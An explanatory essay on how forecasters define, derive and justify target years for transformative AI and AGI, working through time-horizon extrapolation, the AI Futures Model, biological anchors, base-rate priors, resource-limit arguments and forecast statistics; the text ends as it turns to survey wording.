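# How forecasters choose target years for transformative AI and test whether they rest on evidence

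## What a forecast year stands for

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a change doesn't happen on a single day, so forecasters choose narrower events that can be dated, such as software replacing a company's programmers or machines becoming able to do every human job. They publish surveys, mathematical models, scenarios and personal estimates, but most readers encounter the results as a single year.

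Current forecasts range from 2027 to 2116. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary, the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. In the same month Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate for AGI to two or three years, or 2028 to 2029 according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Lee also cites LEAP, an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly, whose median for AGI is 2050. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, quote medians of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for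 "full automation of labor" from a single survey of AI researchers.

### The events that get dated

Much of this spread exists because people are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when steps in the automation of AI research will happen. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a year for an "automated coder", and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives one for a "superhuman AI researcher". Survey questions cover tasks or jobs across the whole economy.

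| Event | What has to be true | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median in the AI Futures Project update |
| Superhuman AI researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues |
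| AGI, as Hassabis uses the word | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | AI outdoes the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050 |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (FAOL) | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

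Forecasts that use the same term may refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues give two definitions of HLMI, one in which machines outperform people at every task and an older, much less demanding one in which they carry out most professions as well as a typical human. Company heads also differ in their definitions. Hassabis has proposed a test in which engineers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) compares his date with an earlier projection by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, and notes that the two men's definitions differ.

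Forecast events also fall at different stages between the laboratory and the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change. The gaps between these stages can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so forecasters shouldn't assume the same delay for AI. Still, a computer scientist who forecasts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

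Differences in definition do not explain all the disagreement between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing. Readers need a definition to tell whether forecasters disagree about timing or about what they are forecasting, and to grade the forecast later. Benaich grades his own predictions each year, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous ten. Lee complains that "AGI 2027" came with no definition, so in a year's time there will be nothing to grade it against.

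### A distribution over dates

Once a forecaster has defined the event, their belief about its timing is a probability distribution, with some chance for 2027, some for 2028, and so on, usually with a remainder for "much later" or "never". The *cumulative probability* for a date is the chance that the event has happened by then. The *median year* is the year by which that chance reaches 50%, and the *10th and 90th percentiles* are the dates by which it reaches 10% and 90%. The *modal year* is the single most likely year for the event, and the *mean* is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before that year.

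An example shows how far apart these can lie. Let the waiting time, counted from 1 January 2027, follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 5 years and a sigma of 0.9. In a lognormal distribution the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. A sigma of 0.9 means that one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.5 (e to the power 0.9), so that roughly two thirds of the probability lies between 2 and 12 years. The chance that the event has happened after *t* years is Φ((ln *t* − ln 5) / 0.9), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. That gives:

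| Year | Chance it happens in that year | Chance it has happened by year's end | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 2028 | 11.7% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| 2029 | 13.1% | 28.5% | 15.5% |
| 2030 | 11.7% | 40.2% | 16.4% |
| 2031 | 9.8% | 50.0% | 16.4% |
| 2032 | 8.0% | 58.0% | 16.1% |
| 2036 | 3.6% | 77.9% | 14.1% |

The peak of the curve, the mode, is at 5 × exp(−0.9²) = 2.2 years, or about March 2029. The median is January 2032. The mean is 5 × exp(0.9²/2) = 7.5 years, which falls in mid-2034. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from mid-2028 to late 2042. Someone with this forecast can therefore report 2029, 2032 or 2034 without error or dishonesty. Although 2029 is the most likely year, the event has only a 13% chance of falling in it. The probability of the event "by 2030" is 28.5% if the speaker means the start of that year and 40.2% if the speaker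 means the end.

The mode, median and mean fall in that order because the distribution has a long right tail. The event cannot happen before now, but it can be delayed by decades, and those late dates make the mean later without moving the mode. Real forecasts tend to have this shape too. The AI Futures Project told a reader that apparent delays may make its forecasters less certain, because they project slower growth in computing power and human labour in later years, and the probability spreads over more years.

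Early in 2026, several newspapers confused these measures when they reported that Kokotajlo's group had pushed back its date. The group, AI Futures Project, objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the Guardian, the Independent and others had compared its old mode with a new figure that was not a mode. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a shift of about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Comparing the new median with a mode of 2027 makes the shift appear to be about three and a half years.

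One of the figures in that confusion was the date a model gives when every input is set to its median value. This date is neither the mode nor the median of the forecast, and it can differ a good deal from the median. Suppose an event needs two ingredients that arrive independently, each with a 50% chance of being ready by the end of 2030. With both inputs at their medians, the model gives the end of 2030, but the chance that both ingredients are ready by then is 25%.

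Some forecasts have no specific median year to report. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared ten forecasts with data from 2022 and listed each one's probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with its 10%, median and 90% dates. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model gave a 6% chance by 2030 and 20% by 2100. Its 10% date is 2044 and its median is after 2100, and either could be reported as the forecast year. Davidson focused instead on the probability of transformative AI by 2036, given that none existed by 2020. Epoch AI also warned that the ten forecasts are for slightly different events, so any average of them needs caution.

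### Estimate, checkpoint, setting and goal

The forecast years discussed so far are *estimates*, which summarize what someone believes about timing. Evidence for an estimate has to bear on how soon the event will come. Examples are rates of progress, remaining obstacles, and past rates of success at similar problems.

A *checkpoint* is a year fixed by the person asking, for which the forecaster supplies a probability. Only the probability needs evidence. Holden Karnofsky, whose forecast is among Epoch AI's ten, gave more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within 15 years (by 2036), about 50% within 40 years (by 2060) and about two thirds this century. These are convenient distances from the time of writing, and 2060 is also his median only because he put the probability by then at about half. Epoch AI filled in its table by fitting a curve through his points for 2060 and 2100. The table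 therefore shows a 10% chance by 2024 and a 24% chance by 2030, neither of which Karnofsky had stated. Epoch AI cautioned that the curve would miss important aspects of his beliefs.

A *scenario* needs a year because its events have to happen at some time. Sarma and colleagues compare scenarios with defence planning, in which officials prepare for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding without first agreeing how probable they are. The evidence for a scenario's year has to show that the events could happen then, but not that they probably will. *AI 2027*, however, did use a year close to the one its writers thought most likely, Eli Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

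A *goal* is a year by which an organisation intends to have done something. The relevant evidence is the organisation's resources, plans and record with earlier goals. An organisation may choose a goal earlier than its own median forecast to put pressure on its staff, in which case the year does not represent anyone's belief about timing.

Someone with the lognormal belief above could give January 2032 as an estimate, put the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 at 40%, set a story in 2029 and ask a team to aim for 2028. A critic or supporter who treats 2028 or 2029 as that person's prediction has misread the date.

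### Conditions and adjustments

A *conditional forecast* predicts when an event will happen if something else holds. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition matters because they may think a slowdown is quite possible, or may be urging one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post about the same forecasts, thezvi remarks that timelines become longer if laboratories or governments act together to limit the pace.

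Suppose the lognormal belief holds only if there is no slowdown. The forecaster gives a slowdown a 30% chance and thinks it would double the waiting time, which puts the median in that case at ten years. Weighting the two cases 70 to 30 gives an overall median of February 2033, thirteen months later than the conditional one. A newspaper that prints "2032" without the condition presents the conditional median as the overall forecast.

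Forecasters themselves can be inconsistent about the condition. In its August post *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the AI Futures Project admitted that its supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its members had explicitly assumed there would be none. It has since made all its forecasts conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than guessing at the chance of various slowdowns. Because the condition became firm only in August, its earlier and later dates may not be directly comparable.

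An *all-things-considered forecast* is the forecaster's own belief after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August post, thought these figures too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%, partly because of rough input data and unknown obstacles. A forecaster can adjust different milestones in opposite directions. In January 2026 Lifland placed the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did. He placed top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, about a year and a half *earlier* than the model did, because the model omitted the automation of chip research and of the wider economy.

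These corrections are judgements, and they can improve on the model. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, and by August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. But a correction can also move a forecast to the year the forecaster already wanted. Readers who have both the model's figure and the adjusted one can at least see how much the correction changed the forecast.

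### When a year rests on evidence

A forecast year rests on evidence if different evidence would have led the forecaster to choose a different year. Citing evidence is not enough, because a forecaster can settle on 2030 first and look for supporting charts afterwards.

In November 2026, Lifland moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues named a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, as the largest single influence on their new forecasts. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that a combined test score for the company's internal models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged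 from 1.1 to 2.9.

The lognormal belief can illustrate how a forecast year would depend on such a measurement. Suppose that the belief leaves out any acceleration, and that the forecaster now expects all remaining progress to run faster by METR's factor. Every waiting time is then divided by that factor. A factor of 1.9 shortens the median wait from five years to 2.6 and moves the date to August 2029. A factor of 1.1 would have given July 2031, and 2.9 would have given September 2028. Real models are more complicated, and a speed-up in test scores need not carry over to everything else that the event requires. But a forecaster who reasons this way can say in advance which year each result would lead to, whereas one who would have announced August 2029 after any of the three results did not base that date on METR's measurement.

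Outsiders can check only part of the actual chain of reasoning. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the specific evidence. METR also estimates that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this a guess. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, however, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real tasks AI completes has grown far more slowly than benchmark trends imply. If the November forecasts rest on evidence, the forecasters should be able to say how much later the year would be if Naam's data proved the better guide.

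The question is harder to settle for a public figure. Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, of around 2030 in May 2026 and of 2028 or 2029 in October, according to Tom's Guide, though Free Press Journal notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures. He attributes some of the change to progress with AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Neither remark shows whether the progress or the wish to persuade moved the date, because we don't know what he would have said in October if the agents had fallen short of his expectations.

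## Deriving a year from trends and models

Forecasters who use an explicit model derive a target year in five steps. They choose a measurable quantity, set the value that would count as the arrival of transformative AI, estimate how fast the quantity is growing, calculate when it will reach that value, and adjust the date for whatever the calculation leaves out.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies to find when it would reach $100 trillion a year, which is most of the world economy. Starting from about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, revenue would take six years to increase the necessary 5,000-fold (ln 5,000 / ln 4.1 = 6.0), reaching the threshold at the end of 2031. The starting revenue and growth rate are measurements, but the threshold is a judgement, a weakness shared by most models of this kind. The group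 concedes that it is unclear what revenue would count as AGI, and that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

AI Futures Project gives more weight to METR's *time horizon*, which in April 2026 it considered the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes successfully in half of its attempts. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. Both measure task difficulty, not how long the system can run unattended.

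If the horizon doubles every *D* months, the wait until it reaches a target is

t = D × log₂(H_target / H_now)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. Starting from there, if an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow 645-fold, which is 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months and gives a date of May 2029. A forecaster who requires three working years (6,000 hours) needs 10.9 doublings. At 5.5 months per doubling, that takes 60 months and gives April 2031.

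| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | May 2029 | July 2030 |
| Three working years | December 2029 | April 2031 |

The growth rate affects the date more than the starting horizon or the target does. Tripling the target adds 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months. Lengthening the doubling time by six weeks adds 14 to 16 months, because it delays every doubling. If Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon were twice the measured one, the date would move one doubling earlier, from May 2029 to January 2029.

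### What METR has measured

METR finds the doubling time by fitting a line through the horizons of successive AI systems, plotted on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks instead of 170. Its doubling times give very different dates for a one-year horizon, again starting from 3.1 hours in April 2026:

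| Systems and tasks in the fit | Doubling time | Date of a one-year 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, new tasks where available | 196.5 days | April 2031 |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165.3 days | July 2030 |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 130.8 days | August 2029 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 88.6 days | July 2028 |

METR fitted these rates to 50% horizons, but it finds the 80% trend very similar. Its interval for the 130.8-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, which would put the date between January 2029 and May 2030. Replacing the old tasks with the new ones brings the date forward by more than ten months, although the two fits cover mostly the same AI systems. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which steepened the line between them. Adding systems up to April 2026 has changed METR's doubling times little.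 Poleg's *Data Dashboard* gives them as about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

A forecaster still has to decide which period to project forward. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the new figures, expects progress to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts, from 2024, but they can't sustain that pace once it takes up a sizable share of their computing power. Kokotajlo leaned towards the same explanation in December 2025. But in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member writes that the longer trend had implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that forecasts made a month earlier already felt "much too conservative". The data to April show no slowdown, but one could still begin later in the year.

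The horizons themselves come from another fit. METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks, runs each AI system on every task several times, and fits a curve for the chance that the system succeeds on a task of length *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends on the shape of the whole curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores. Despite the higher scores, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours, because a few failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the curve. Other reasonable curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Earlier that month,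 METR had corrected an error that flattened its curves, and the correction reduced recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

These changes alter a horizon substantially but move the forecast date only slightly, since a factor of two shifts it by one doubling time. Errors that grow with task length affect the date more because they change the growth rate. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. By its own analysis, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that if the estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* adds that the leading systems of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's data held only 14 tasks. The topics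 of those tasks were public, so a company could have improved its result by training on similar work, even inadvertently.

METR is also running short of tasks hard enough to measure the best systems. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, with the best systems completing almost all of them. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% figure of 3.1 hours is below that limit, but it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and METR lacks the long tasks needed to determine the curve's shape.

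### How long a horizon is long enough

Nobody has measured what horizon an automated coder needs. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so a one-year target is more than 60 times as long as any of them. It is also unclear what a year-long horizon would mean, because METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require working with others. METR says its tasks cannot show whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works alone for three years, because none of the tasks involves interacting with a person.

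Forecasters disagree widely about the target horizon. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it might take 100 years. With a four-month doubling time, AI reaches one month (167 working hours) in March 2028 and 100 years in August 2031. The targets differ 1,200-fold, but the dates are only about three and a half years apart, so steady exponential growth makes a vague target tolerable. The choice of target matters more if growth is slower. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, the same two targets are about five and a half years apart.

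METR's original paper chose a more modest target, a 50% horizon of one month (167 working hours), and its long-run trend reached that in 2030. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. From there, even at the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon would reach one month in early 2028.

The target year also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI system to operate a computer by sight. If these computer-use horizons also doubled every four months, they would reach any given length 21 to 27 months later than the software horizons. A date for an automated coder is therefore too early for an event that requires machines to do all office work, unless the coder speeds up progress in the other kinds of work.

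### The AI Futures Model and its April 2026 inputs

In April 2026, AI Futures Project changed both inputs varied in the table above. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The group gave three reasons: METR's new task set showed a faster trend than the old one, newly tested systems (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6) had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and the group had further analysed the doubling time implied by the existing data. Kokotajlo's four-month figure is a judgement, but it lies between METR's measured estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

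Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". The evidence for this change is much weaker. A system's performance on tasks of a few hours is only indirect evidence of how long a horizon would let a company do without its programmers, and the group didn't publish a rule connecting the two. In the simple formula, the two changes move the date from April 2031, the more pessimistic counterpart to December 2029, to May 2029. The faster doubling accounts for about 16 of those 23 months and the lower target for the rest.

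After these changes, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was mid-2028, almost a year earlier than the formula gives with his own two inputs. The formula gives a still later date, about September 2029, when it starts from the data he had. Opus 4.6, the latest system in the update, had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

The difference comes from what plain extrapolation leaves out. The AI Futures Model plots the time horizon against *effective compute*, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms and data, instead of against the calendar. The AI Futures Project then makes three main corrections:

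- Growth in computing power and research staff may slow, which delays the date.
- AI systems increasingly speed up the research that produces their successors, which brings it forward.
- Each doubling of the horizon may take less effective compute than the one before, which also brings it forward. Growth of this kind is *superexponential*.

The model runs many simulations with different input values and collects the resulting dates into a distribution. Some values come from data, and the group describes the rest as "intuitive guesses".

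A small speedup with each doubling can account for the missing year. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 8% less time than the one before. The 9.3 doublings to a one-year horizon then take 27 months instead of 37, and the date becomes July 2028. The horizon would become infinite after 4 / 0.08 = 50 months, in June 2030. The 8% is an illustration, not the group's own setting, because its model measures the doublings in effective compute, but it shows how much the assumption can change the date. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth with exponential growth in December 2025 and kept his other inputs, his date moved five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, exponential growth gave 2030.

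Lifland defends the assumption in his interview with AXRP. He argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so their time horizon must at some point become infinite, which an ordinary exponential never does. He also thinks that someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replies that the horizon depends on which tasks METR includes and that METR derives task lengths only from people who succeeded. An AI system could therefore beat most people at hard tasks and still have a finite horizon.

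Even if Lifland is right about the eventual shape of the curve, the argument does not show when it begins to bend. He set the rate mainly from his own intuitions about how hard long tasks are relative to short ones, with some weight on fitting past data. METR found that for systems released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later statistical analysis, argues that the data are compatible with more than one growth curve. According to METR, changing this one input can move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

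This sensitivity led Thomas Kwa, one of the main contributors to the time-horizon work, to build a model without time horizons, with 8 inputs compared with the AI Futures Model's 33. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the share *f* of AI research tasks that machines can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and people concentrate on the tasks that remain. The human contribution to each remaining task is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), so automating half the tasks doubles it and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Kwa calls his input values educated guesses. Without time horizons, the forecast depends more on one of the most influential of these, the increase in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% automation, which he estimates at between about 4.5 and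 67 times.

By August, AI Futures Project shared some of these doubts and admitted that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. It now prefers to extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19 / 1), or about 21 months, and gives May 2028.

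The required uplift is easier to reason about than a required horizon, but present uplift is harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees put their uplift at about 4 on average, but Kokotajlo thinks this is probably too high. With a present uplift of 1.04, his other two inputs would give April 2030.

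### Biological anchors

Before METR published its horizons, forecasters had no comparable trend in what AI systems could do, so several of them extrapolated computing power and used the brain to decide how much would be enough. Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to predict AGI by 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" asked how much computation it would take to *train* a system comparable to a brain, as opposed to running one. Her method looks for the first year *t* in which

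spending(t) × computation per dollar(t) × algorithmic efficiency(t) ≥ R

where *R* is the computation that training would require with the algorithms available when the forecast was made. Because nobody knows *R*, Cotra used several candidates. Among them were the computation that a human brain performs in a lifetime, the computation that evolution performed in producing the brain, and amounts derived from the number of parameters in the brain or the genome. Each candidate has its own probability distribution and a weight *w*, so the chance of arrival by year *t* is the weighted sum

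P(t) = Σ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ ≤ affordable effective compute in t)

According to Epoch AI, the requirements range from 10²⁴ operations at the low end of the lifetime anchor to 10⁵² at the high end of the evolution anchor. If affordable effective compute grew tenfold every two years, crossing that range would take 56 years. The forecast year therefore depends heavily on how forecasters weight the anchors. They can measure past hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress, but they have to judge how long those trends will last and whether any biological quantity indicates how much computation a machine needs.

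Epoch AI's summary of the report gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and a median of 2052. Two years later, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. She had lowered her threshold for transformative AI and become more confident that scaling up deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would be enough to reach it.

Later models kept her way of setting the requirement but added the effect of AI on AI research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model divides research on software and hardware into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of them to all of them. With Davidson's own settings, the model originally gave 2040. AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and that with updated data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE,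 a related model from Epoch AI, gives 2034. AI Futures Project no longer bases the requirement on the brain because it regards trends in benchmark scores as better evidence of how much effective compute AGI will need.

### A hazard rate from failed attempts

Davidson's earlier "semi-informative priors" model does not try to measure how close AI has come. It treats the history of AI research as a series of trials, all of them failures so far, and estimates the chance that the next one succeeds. The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after *n* failures. The rule implies a one-in-two chance on the very first trial, which is absurd for a new field of research, so Davidson considered a family of rules with other starting values. If the first trial has a chance *p*, one such rule is

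chance on the next trial after n failures = 1 / (n + 1/p)

chance of success within the next m trials = m / (n + m + 1/p − 1)

The first expression is a hazard rate that falls with every failure. Each calendar year counts as one trial, starting in 1956, the usual birth date of the field. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 300, a value picked here for illustration, the chance is 4%. Because the hazard rate keeps falling, the chance of success takes another 65 years from 2020 to reach 50% under Laplace's rule, and another 363 years in the more cautious version. The model can therefore give a meaningful probability for 2036 and still have a median after 2100.

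The only observation in this calculation is that transformative AI had not arrived by 2020. The forecaster chooses the starting date, the chance of success on the first trial and what counts as a trial. If each year of one researcher's work is a trial, a growing field has more trials every year, so the chance per calendar year can rise even while the chance per trial falls. Starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the probability of arrival by 2036 under Laplace's rule from 20% to 43%.

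Defenders of this method can argue that it guards against treating every burst of progress as the final one. Critics usually object that it ignores what the failed attempts achieved, so a year in which AI systems learn to write most of a company's software counts the same as a year without progress. Epoch AI's staff rated Davidson's model the best of those that rely on such base rates, but gave it an average weight of 0.28, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong contest records, moved its dates much earlier, largely because it shifted from base rates towards models of current progress. Davidson's next model, the Full Takeoff Model, also used current progress.

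### Why some forecasts favour the years before 2030

A separate argument singles out the period up to about 2030 on the grounds that AI progress depends on resources whose growth cannot last. It has three premises:

1. Progress comes largely from growth in computing power and research staff.
2. These cannot keep growing at their present rates into the 2030s, because investment, chip production, electricity and the supply of researchers are all limited.
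3. Nothing else will make up for the slowdown.

If all three hold, AI systems will make more progress toward transformative AI in each year before the slowdown than in each year after it, and transformative AI is more likely to arrive in any given earlier year than in any given later one.

The evidence for the first premise is mostly that larger training runs have long been associated with better systems. In most of AI Futures Project's simulations, however, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI. The premise can still hold, because staff and computing power for experiments produce better software, but the link to chips and power stations is less direct.

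In support of the second premise, Lifland told AXRP that investment and chip production could not keep growing as they had, and that Anthropic had been roughly tripling its research staff each year. Over a long enough period, such growth becomes implausible. A company with 1,000 researchers that tripled its research staff every year would have 81,000 after four years. METR's simpler model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, in line with Epoch AI's near-term estimates, and a decade at that rate would multiply it by about 14,000. The present rates are estimated from data, but forecasters have to judge when they will end. In Kwa's model, the growth of computing power slows to 2-fold a year in 2030 and gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058, and the growth of human labour drops from 100% a year to 10% after 2029. AI Futures Project says only that there is "a significant chance"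 of a slowdown in the near future.

Of these limits, money is the one that evidence from 2026 most clearly challenges. AI Futures Project noted in April that Anthropic's annualized revenue had continued to grow tenfold a year past $10 billion, and that its programming tool Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion nine months after release. Companies with such revenue can pay for more chips. By August, Halstead expected more investment than the group's model allowed for, because the model's projections dated from December. But companies can't immediately turn revenue into chip factories, power plants or experienced researchers, and the group assumes that revenue growth will slow to between five- and sevenfold a year.

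The third premise is the most disputed. AI systems may do the work of researchers whom companies can no longer recruit, so research effort could keep growing after hiring slows. Kwa's model includes this effect, and it reaches 99% automation in 2032 even though it assumes the slowdown in computing power and hiring. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Companies might also find new ways to turn resources into better systems, as they did with reinforcement learning. But if gains from reinforcement learning fade, as its critics expect, progress could slow before 2030, and the argument would favour an earlier period.

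Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than people sometimes suppose. A forecaster starting in January 2027 might think that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of producing the event. In Kwa's model, software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. That is 1.11 tenfold increases, which gives an 11% chance of arrival each year. If growth falls to 4-fold a year from 2030, the annual chance drops to 6%.

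| | No slowdown | Slowdown from 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in each year, 2027–2029 | 11% | 11% |
| Chance of arrival in 2030 | 11% | 6% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2029 | 33% | 33% |
| Median | June 2031 | October 2032 |

The limit on resources does not change the chance of arrival before 2030, but it makes arrival in the following years less likely and moves the median 16 months later. A forecaster can use it to explain why the annual chance falls after 2030, but needs separate evidence, such as a horizon trend and a defensible target, to claim that the event will probably happen before then. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s, and that no one has independently validated the most influential of these models.

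## How the wording of a question moves the year

Surveys rely on many people's judgement rather than a trend line. The resulting year depends partly on the wording of the question. The best evidence for this comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 with nearly identical questions.

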